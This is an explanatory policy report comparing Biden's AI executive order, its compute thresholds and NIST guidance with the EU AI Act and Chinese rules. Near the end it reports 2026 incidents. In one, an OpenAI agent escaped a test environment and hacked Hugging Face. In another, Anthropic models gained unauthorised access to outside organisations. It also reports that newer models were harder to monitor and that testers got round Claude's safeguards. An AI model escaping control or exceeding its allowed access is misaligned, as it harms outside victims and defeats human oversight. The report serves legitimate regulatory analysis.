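The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came from Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly. She also thought that policymakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

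When Hooker wrote, no model in use met the order's threshold. She took this as a sign that regulators were acting on beliefs about future models instead of examining the harms of existing ones. She called compute thresholds in their current form "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, recommends that governments consider other measures alongside compute, thresholds that change over time, and clearer rules for counting operations.

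Heim and Koessler accept much of this. More compute usually reduces a model's errors in prediction, fewer errors usually improve its abilities, and better abilities can increase risk. None of these links is exact, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would generally rely on capability tests to decide what precautions a developer must take.

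Other regulators also use simple numerical thresholds. The EU, for instance, imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in its member countries. A platform that large could do a lot of damage, even though its size doesn't prove that it harms anyone.

This defence works well for Biden's order because a company covered by mistake only had to file reports. In a podcast quoted by KSL, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 operations was "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". Under the order, the developer could have trained and released that model after filing the required reports. His question is a much stronger objection to a licence, which a regulator could refuse.

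Missing dangerous models is a worse failure for a compute threshold than catching harmless ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to this concern by arguing that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, but by 2024 Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, thought the measure was starting to become obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models.

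Jernite also pointed out that a product built with little compute can still do harm because many people use it. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules, such as those on biased hiring software, should not depend on compute.

### Ways to stay under the line

Kaushik, a policy analyst, warned Henshall that a threshold could encourage companies to get similar performance from less compute, particularly if the reports might expose trade secrets. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that developers with little compute, including start-ups, universities and most Chinese companies, already had a strong incentive to use it efficiently, and often published their methods for anyone to copy.

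Developers probably had little temptation to stay below the order's compute threshold to avoid reporting, because the paperwork cost so little compared with a training run. General efficiency gains mattered more, because they could bring capable models below the threshold even if nobody was trying to avoid reporting.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates the effects of four techniques that raise a model's abilities without a matching rise in training compute.

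| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on specially chosen data | About 2 per cent better performance once the extra training reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses an existing model to help train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
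| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76 per cent less training compute | Allow for the saving |
| More inference | Lets the model use more computing power to answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Take inference into account |

The fine-tuning gap came partly from the order's unclear wording. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tune it with another 2 × 10^25. The total is above the 10^26 threshold, but Pistillo and Villalobos observe that the order didn't make clear whether both stages counted.

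Heim and Koessler would have counted only the first stage of training. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the compute used in that stage, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so counting every version would be a large burden for little gain. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for such gains, which is another argument against a threshold as high as 10^26.

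Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher is above the threshold, its developer has to report it, so officials at least know that the teacher exists. But a developer whose teacher is just below the threshold could use it to train a student with the same or better abilities, and would not have to report either model.

Inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question, is the hardest of the four to account for in a threshold based on training compute. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and working longer often improves the results. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for mathematics and coding, a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 by using 100,000 to a million times more compute at inference.

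Such heavy use is expensive, which limits what an ordinary criminal could do with a small model but limits a government or a large company much less. Regulators also can't know during training how much computing power each answer will later use, so counting inference would give up one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is that regulators can apply it in advance.

### Which models crossed the threshold?

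Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the end of 2024. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, less than a month after Trump revoked the order. The threshold therefore never applied to a publicly known finished model. But the reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training, and xAI must have planned Grok 3 while the order was in force.

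Epoch's estimates show how unevenly leading models crossed the line:

| Model | Epoch's estimate of training compute | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 (low precision) | 38 per cent |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 (low precision) | 64 per cent |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 per cent |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | about 500 per cent |

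Epoch AI has described Grok 4's training run as the largest known. It also judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into improving a smaller model after the main training run. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 would have fallen below the order's threshold, even though it was OpenAI's flagship model and ChatGPT had prompted much of the concern in Washington.

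This is strong evidence against a fixed compute line as the only trigger, but the estimates are uncertain. GPT-4.5 would cross the threshold if its true compute were just 56 per cent higher than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch also inferred the compute of some models, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from their scores on standard tests. Those estimates cannot be used to test whether compute predicts ability, because Epoch assumed that it does when making them.

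Heim and Koessler expected that if the link between compute and capability weakened, it would do so gradually. GPT-5 suggests it could also weaken from one product to the next, when a developer finds a way to improve its models with less compute. When federal pre-release review returned in 2026, the government used a classified capability trigger instead of a compute threshold.

The threshold also began to cover more models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. The number of companies would grow more slowly, because one company can train several of these models, but a regulator would have many more reports to read, including some on models well behind the frontier.

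Updating the threshold would not have been simple, because there were reasons to move it in both directions. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which favors a lower threshold. But the computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years, so smaller organizations would be able to afford to cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would keep attention on the leading models, but a model dangerous enough to report one year could fall outside the rule the next, even if its abilities had not changed. The drafters told the Secretary of Commerce to keep the threshold up to date but did not say which of these considerations should take priority.

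## How were NIST guidance and existing agencies meant to do a regulator's work?

NIST would probably have had to develop any capability test good enough to replace the compute threshold. Biden asked NIST to describe good practice for AI developers, and dozens of other federal bodies to deal with AI in their own fields. Together they were meant to do much of the work of a licensing agency. But NIST could not compel anyone to follow its advice, and most of the other bodies had no authority over a model until someone put it to a particular use.

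### A standards laboratory

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists maintain the country's units of measurement, calibrate instruments and write technical standards on subjects as different as encryption and fire safety.

The drafters don't appear to have published their reasons for choosing NIST, but some are easy to guess. A 2020 law already required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, so Biden needed no new power from Congress. The work also suited the agency, because the lack of reliable tests that Prabhakar complained about is a measurement problem. Companies are also usually more open with a body that can't punish them.

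In 2013 Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework for operators of critical infrastructure. Many companies adopted it, and in 2017 Trump required federal agencies to use it. Given this precedent, Biden's staff may have hoped that voluntary guidance on AI would become binding in the same way.

### The AI RMF in a hospital

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* explains that governing applies to the whole organization, while the other three functions can be applied to a particular system.

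Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It might use the framework like this:

- **Govern:** The hospital decides who can approve an AI tool, who is responsible for it afterwards and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** Staff write down what the software is for, whom it affects and what happens if it is wrong. They learn that the vendor trained it mostly on adults.
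- **Measure:** They run it on last year's records. It flags 150 of the 200 patients who developed sepsis, but only 20 of the 40 who were children.
- **Manage:** The hospital uses the software only for adults, keeps its nurses' existing checks, and reviews every missed case.

For adults, the software found 130 of 160 cases, or about 81 per cent. The hospital must decide whether that is good enough, because NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept. NIST advises organizations to stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks, but each organization judges whether its risks are unacceptable. Under a licensing system, a public official would make that judgement.

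### What NIST wrote for the order

The order gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to write its main guidance. On that day, NIST published three finished documents and a draft of a fourth. One of the three was a plan for working with other countries on AI standards, and the other two advised organizations that build or use AI.

A profile applies the AI RMF's functions to a specific setting, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* site, and the Generative AI Profile applies them to generative AI. It lists 12 risks, including confident false statements, leaks of personal data and help with chemical or biological weapons. It also suggests just over 200 actions, about half as many as the April draft, and organizations choose the ones that fit their work.

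The other advice document extends NIST's guide to secure software development. Ordinary software security deals mainly with flaws in code, but an attacker can also corrupt an AI model by slipping harmful examples into its training data. NIST therefore advises developers to check that data for signs of tampering and to protect the model's weights from theft.

The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came from the new US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST. Before building a model, a developer would estimate how people might misuse it, partly from the abilities of similar models. It would then plan how to manage those risks, guard the model against theft, test it, and release it only once the risks were under control. The developer would watch for misuse after release and publish information about its methods throughout.

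These steps resemble the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for a licence, but the developer would decide for itself whether it had met them. The institute issued a second draft in January 2025, days before Trump revoked the order.

### How advice can become an obligation

Officials and judges can give voluntary guidance legal force by referring to it. The order did this most directly by tying the reporting duty to NIST's red-teaming guidance. But in June 2024 Stanford's HAI institute, which tracked the order line by line, still listed that guidance as "in progress". The July draft on misuse covered some of the same topics but was not final, so the order's interim rule on test results seems to have stayed in place until the revocation.

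The process for critical infrastructure was also slow. The Department of Homeland Security published its safety guidelines, based partly on the AI RMF, in April 2024. The order then allowed 240 days for steps towards making them compulsory, and that period ended in late December, less than four weeks before Trump took office.

Federal purchasing offered a quicker route, because an agency can put a technical standard into a contract without writing a regulation. The White House had done something similar with ordinary software since 2022, when it told agencies to get a statement from their suppliers that they followed NIST's secure-development practices. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum with the rules the order had called for on agencies' own use of AI, and encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF. A second memorandum that autumn covered buying AI.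 A supplier that refused such contract terms would lose the sale, but the terms did not apply to developers that sold nothing to the government. The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025.

Courts could also use NIST's guidance in lawsuits over harm caused by AI. In a negligence case, the injured person must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and published guidance can be evidence of what a careful company does. A company that ignored the Generative AI Profile might have to explain why.

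Following common practice doesn't guarantee that a company will win, though. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugboats' owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer could likewise follow NIST's advice and still lose. Lawsuits also work only after someone has been hurt, and nobody can predict how much weight a court will give the guidance.

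### Credit for compliance in Colorado and Texas

State legislatures can offer companies a clearer reward. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given a company a defence against the state's attorney general if it followed a recognized framework, such as the AI RMF, and had found and fixed the violation itself. The legislature repealed the act before it took effect. The replacement, signed in May 2026, has no such defence, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The law firm still advises companies to keep the testing programmes they built to earn the defence.

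The new Colorado law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as employment, housing and lending, but enforcement may start later. xAI had sued over the old law, and a federal court order also bars the attorney general from enforcing the new one until two weeks after the court rules on a request that xAI has yet to file. The period for filing that request starts when the state adopts final rules, which it had not done as of 26 October 2026.

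Texas still gives some legal protection to companies that follow NIST guidance. Its AI law has been in force since January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) protects a company that follows the Generative AI Profile or a similar framework if the company discovers a violation through its own internal review. A company that discovers a violation through red-teaming or other testing is protected whether or not it follows NIST guidance. *TRAIGA*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, makes the protection sound broader than it is by describing a "safe harbor" for companies that substantially comply with a recognized framework.

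The Texas defence is also of limited use because most of the law's prohibitions on private companies apply only to those that act with bad intent, for example by designing a system to encourage suicide. A company that acts in good faith is unlikely to break them. A company that does break the law can still avoid a penalty by fixing a curable violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that a court finds uncurable.

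The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile in setting out a legal defence. NIST is a federal agency with no enforcement powers, but it can in effect change what counts as compliance under that state law by revising its own document.

### The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Raimondo announced an AI safety institute, a new part of NIST that would help carry out the order. The order itself does not mention such an institute. The following February, Raimondo named the institute's leaders, including its director, Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order. She also announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations that would advise on the institute's work.

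On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on testing and reducing risks. This access went further than the order, which had never required companies to let officials examine a model. But the companies signed voluntarily, and the agreements did not let the institute delay a release.

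The institute soon used this access to test models with its British counterpart. They tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published their results in November and December 2024. In most cases, the American testers could get round the safeguards they tried on Claude. Officials learned this from their own tests instead of relying on the developer's report. But the arrangement was limited, because Anthropic did not have to pass the tests before selling the model, and had put it on sale in October, about four weeks before the results appeared.

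Money was a serious constraint. In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for the institute, while cutting NIST's total budget by roughly a tenth. If each technical employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has almost 3,000 staff to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors, along with other users of nuclear material. The British government had started its own AI testing body with £100 million.

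Biden asked for about $50 million to fund the AI Safety Institute in 2025, but Congress mostly extended existing spending that year. The institute was expected to write guidance, develop tests for biological and cyber risks, examine new models from two leading companies and coordinate with foreign governments. It could do some of each, but it could hardly have checked every model above the reporting threshold, let alone run a licensing system. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

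### 150 tasks for more than 50 bodies

The order gave work to many federal bodies besides NIST. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements in the order and found that more than 50 federal bodies had to lead at least one. Offices under the president led 25 and the Commerce Department led 24. The order set deadlines for 108 of the requirements, and about 94 per cent of those deadlines fell within the first year.

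Stanford's researchers suggested two reasons for the rush. Agencies may already have started much of the work, and the White House may have wanted to finish as much as possible before a new president could revoke the order. Their earlier research had also found that agencies were more likely to complete tasks with deadlines, or at least to leave public evidence of completing them.

The largest group of tasks, 21 in all, was about hiring people who understood AI. Biden was therefore giving agencies technical work while telling them to find the people to do it.

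These deadlines did not apply to independent regulators. Presidents had traditionally avoided giving orders to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose members Congress had protected from dismissal without good reason, a protection the Supreme Court upheld in 1935. Biden followed the tradition by encouraging these bodies to act. In February 2025 Trump took a different view of his powers and told independent regulators to submit their important rules to the White House for review.

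### Were the tasks finished on time?

In a statement for the order's first anniversary, quoted in Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024), the White House said agencies had completed "on schedule" every action due that year, more than 100 in all. Independent reviewers were more cautious.

| Who counted | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 90 days after signing | 21 requirements that were due and that the White House called complete | Public evidence for 11 (52 per cent) |
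| Stanford HAI, 180 days after signing | 69 such requirements | Public evidence for 49 (71 per cent) |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), June 2024 | 13 requirements on managing AI and hiring | All 13 implemented |

Agencies may have done more than the figures in Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* show, because a confidential report finished on time could leave outsiders nothing to check. The researchers praised the government's "significant and swift progress", especially compared with earlier orders on AI, but found that agencies varied widely in how much they disclosed.

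The GAO, Congress's audit agency, could see internal documents and interview officials, so its evidence is better. But GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) looked at whether agencies had finished their tasks by June, rather than whether they had finished on time. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for approving new cloud technologies, but issued the final version on 27 June. Agencies had published many drafts by their deadlines, and the White House may have counted these as complete.

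Some of the 13 tasks were also easy to complete. For one, a board had to "consider" giving priority to AI projects, and for another, the government's personnel office had to consider allowing a faster hiring method. None of the 13 concerned the safety of a private company's model. The completion figures are good evidence that the White House could make agencies produce documents quickly, but they don't show whether AI became safer.

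### The case for regulators that already exist

Google and IBM had argued in 2023 that each sector's regulator knows its own field best. The order's first months added a stronger argument, that existing regulators could act quickly. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a computer-generated imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covered voices made with AI. The commission already had the law, the staff and the power to fine that a new AI agency would have needed.

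Some existing regulators could already require companies to get permission before selling products that used AI. By the time Biden signed the order, the Food and Drug Administration had authorized nearly 700 medical devices that used AI. An American company needed a form of licence to sell software that looked for tumours in scans, but not to train a general-purpose model that might do the same.

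Secrecy is another reason to divide the work among agencies. The order told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and its experts can recognize a dangerous answer that a general AI regulator might not be allowed to read.

### Gaps, skills and accountability

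This arrangement has a weakness when one model has many uses. A hospital and a bank, for example, might build products on the same model. Health officials could examine the hospital's diagnostic software and bank examiners could review the bank's loans, but neither would be responsible for checking whether the underlying model could automate a cyberattack. Under the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security could ask the developer about that, and the US AISI could test for it if the developer agreed.

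Agencies also differed in how ready they were. In a separate review, GAO recommended that twelve agencies fully implement AI requirements that already applied to them, including plans for using their regulatory powers over AI. An agency that had not worked out which of its powers covered AI was poorly placed to do part of a licensing agency's job.

Guidance has the clear practical advantage of being faster to produce than regulation. This matters because technical advice that takes years to write may be out of date when it appears. NIST finished the Generative AI Profile within nine months of the order's signing, while the proposed reporting rule was still unfinished when Trump revoked the order almost 15 months after the signing.

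But it is hard to hold anyone accountable when guidance fails. An agency that refuses a licence must give reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. NIST does not certify that companies follow the AI RMF, so a developer can say it does without anyone checking. A false claim may count as deception, but a developer that ignores the framework and makes no claim about it has broken no federal rule.

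## How did the order differ from the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models?

The European Union's AI Act is the closest foreign counterpart to the order's reporting duty. Neither required developers to get a licence before training or releasing a general-purpose model, and both used training compute to decide which models needed closer oversight. But the order only required developers to report information, while the Act also requires them to look for and reduce serious risks in their most capable models, and lets officials fine those that don't.

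The order and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models never applied at the same time. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the duties began on 2 August that year, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models is the part that resembles the order. Other parts ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and regulate "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software.

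| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Presidential order relying on the Defense Production Act | Law passed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25, which the provider can contest |
| Who is notified | US Commerce Department | European Commission |
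| Duties after notification | Further reports on training, security and red-teaming | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Public disclosure | None | Summary of training content, and an official list of models with systemic risk |
| Open-weight models | Same reports as other models | Relief from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk |
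| Penalties | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilfully withholding information | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Repeal | A later president's signature | A new EU law |

### A lower line that developers can contest

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). A developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The order had no procedure for making exceptions in either direction, although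 the Commerce Secretary could have changed its technical conditions.

The US threshold was ten times the European one, which made a large practical difference. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4 was already above the European threshold when Biden signed the order. Grok 2, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B all fall between the two thresholds. The European Commission wanted its threshold to capture the most advanced models of the time, while Biden's officials wanted theirs to exclude every model on the market.

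The Act is also clearer than the order about which computation counts toward its threshold. Its introductory text includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, arguing that research linking compute to performance is based on that run alone.

The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. In the Commission's guidelines, the same figure helps identify general-purpose models. A model that can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 operations normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer takes on the Act's lighter duties.

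The higher of the two European thresholds may change. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review", and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26, the order's figure. The Commission can make such a change without revising the whole law.

### Five duties above the line

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with a significant effect on the EU market. Developers of models in that category must also:

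1. notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it;
2. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming;
3. assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
4. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of *Article 55*;
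5. protect the model, and the equipment that holds it, against cyberattacks and theft.

Only the first duty closely resembles one in the order. On security, the order required a company to describe its protections, while the Act requires them to be adequate. The second and third duties go further still, because the order never clearly told companies to test a model, let alone reduce its risks.

### The Code of Practice

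The Act's wording leaves developers to work out how much testing is enough and how quickly they must report an incident. Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all general-purpose developers. The third, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk. They promise to:

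- write a safety framework that sets out in advance which risks they would accept and what they would do if a model exceeded them;
- examine at least four dangers, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation;
- use independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with some exceptions;
- give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, though they can sometimes send the full version slightly later;
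- send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

A developer that signs the code promises to go ahead with a model only if the developer itself judges the risks acceptable. This is the closest the European system comes to a licence. The AI Office receives the developer's report but does not have to approve it before the model goes on sale.

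OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the signatories of the EU's code of practice, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under *Article 55*, a company that refuses must still show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The code therefore has more legal weight than NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which American developers could ignore without having to offer an alternative.

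### One model under both systems

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^25 operations, on 25,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed. Together the chips perform about 10^19 operations per second, so the training takes 5 × 10^6 seconds, or 58 days.

Under the order, the company would not have had to report this model, because it used half the threshold amount of compute. The company would not have had to disclose the cluster either, because the chips' theoretical maximum is about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the order's threshold for computing clusters. It could have released the model or published its weights without telling the government.

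If the company wants to offer the same model in Europe, the Act applies even though the company is American. The model passes 10^25 operations on the twelfth day of training. The company can calculate this in advance, so it should expect to notify the Commission early in the run or before it begins. It could argue that the model is well behind the frontier, since Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute, but it would need evidence about the model's abilities, and the Commission could reject the argument.

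If the classification stands, the company must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights. A company that has signed the code would also send the AI Office its safety report, but could release the model without waiting for a reply. If the model later helped to shut down a power grid, the company would have two days to make its first report of the incident.

The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. The fixed maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The order's maximum fine for withholding a report was $10,000, and this model would not have required a report.

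### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that September that it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Stan's (2026) headline, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also mentions the power to keep a model off the market. However, the Commission can use this power only to intervene against particular models, and developers don't need clearance for the rest.

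The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the office.

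The safety questions followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

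In November the Commission asked the two American companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December it did not appear to have announced a breach or a fine under these rules.

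So far, the Commission has mainly demanded information, as the order did. Unlike the US government under the order, it can act on an unsatisfactory answer. It is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Act may not apply to the incidents that prompted the safety questions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model still in testing, even if it attacks someone.

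A Commission official disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. He said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, which may help the Commission.

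The official's reading makes sense as policy, since a hack harms its victim just as much if the model was unreleased. It fits the text less well, because a company doesn't normally place a product on the market by losing control of it. The developers' argument would be weaker if the model was already on sale when the test went wrong.

Biden's order avoided this problem by covering companies that were developing a model above the threshold, or planning to, whether or not they ever sold it. It therefore applied more clearly to unreleased models than the EU Act did, although it did not require companies to report an escape promptly.

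### Speed against staying power

The best argument for the order's approach is speed. Biden's Commerce Department sent out its first compulsory survey 88 days after he signed the order. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the original text had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The Commission could not fine a model developer until more than five years after the proposal.

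In February 2024, Raul and Mushka predicted in *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* that the order's requirements would almost certainly be in force before the EU adopted and implemented its law. They were right about the reporting duty, but it lasted less than a year after that first survey.

Detailed law also depends on technical standards and working enforcement authorities. The standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that the EU legislated for more than it could administer. But the delay did not affect the general-purpose rules, which rely on the Code of Practice and a single enforcer in Brussels.

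The Act is more expensive to comply with than the order, because evaluations, outside testers and strong security must cost far more than the paperwork BIS proposed. However, the leading developers had already promised in July 2023 to do much of this work. The burden is more of a concern for a smaller company that crosses 10^25 operations for the first time, which the Act's lower threshold makes more likely.

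In return, the EU got rules that no single politician can cancel. The 2026 postponement shows that legislators can still weaken the Act, but they needed a new law to do so, whereas Trump ended the order on his first day in office. Companies therefore have more reason to invest in compliance, and officials have time to learn from what companies submit. Biden could not have made his rules as durable without an act of Congress.

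The value of the sanctions is less certain, because there is no known case of the Commission using them against a model developer. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

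The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, but it still depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a company used and how its model performed in tests.

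## How did the order compare with China's model filing and the UK's voluntary testing?

When Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, China already required companies to file their chatbots with the state's internet regulator and wait for the result before opening them to the public. Two days later, the British government opened a summit where it asked the leading developers to help test new models, though no law compelled them to. The US order required American developers to report, which no British law did, but they did not have to wait for an answer as Chinese companies did.

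### A chatbot's route to the Chinese public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August. They were milder than the CAC's April draft, which would have made companies responsible for the truth of whatever their models produced. The final version calls for companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

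The strictest duties fall on services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a phrase broad enough to cover almost any chatbot open to everyone. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch one. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data and drops any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy".
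2. It tests the model with prepared questions and writes up a security assessment.
3. It files the service with the CAC's provincial office and, separately, files the algorithm with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement.
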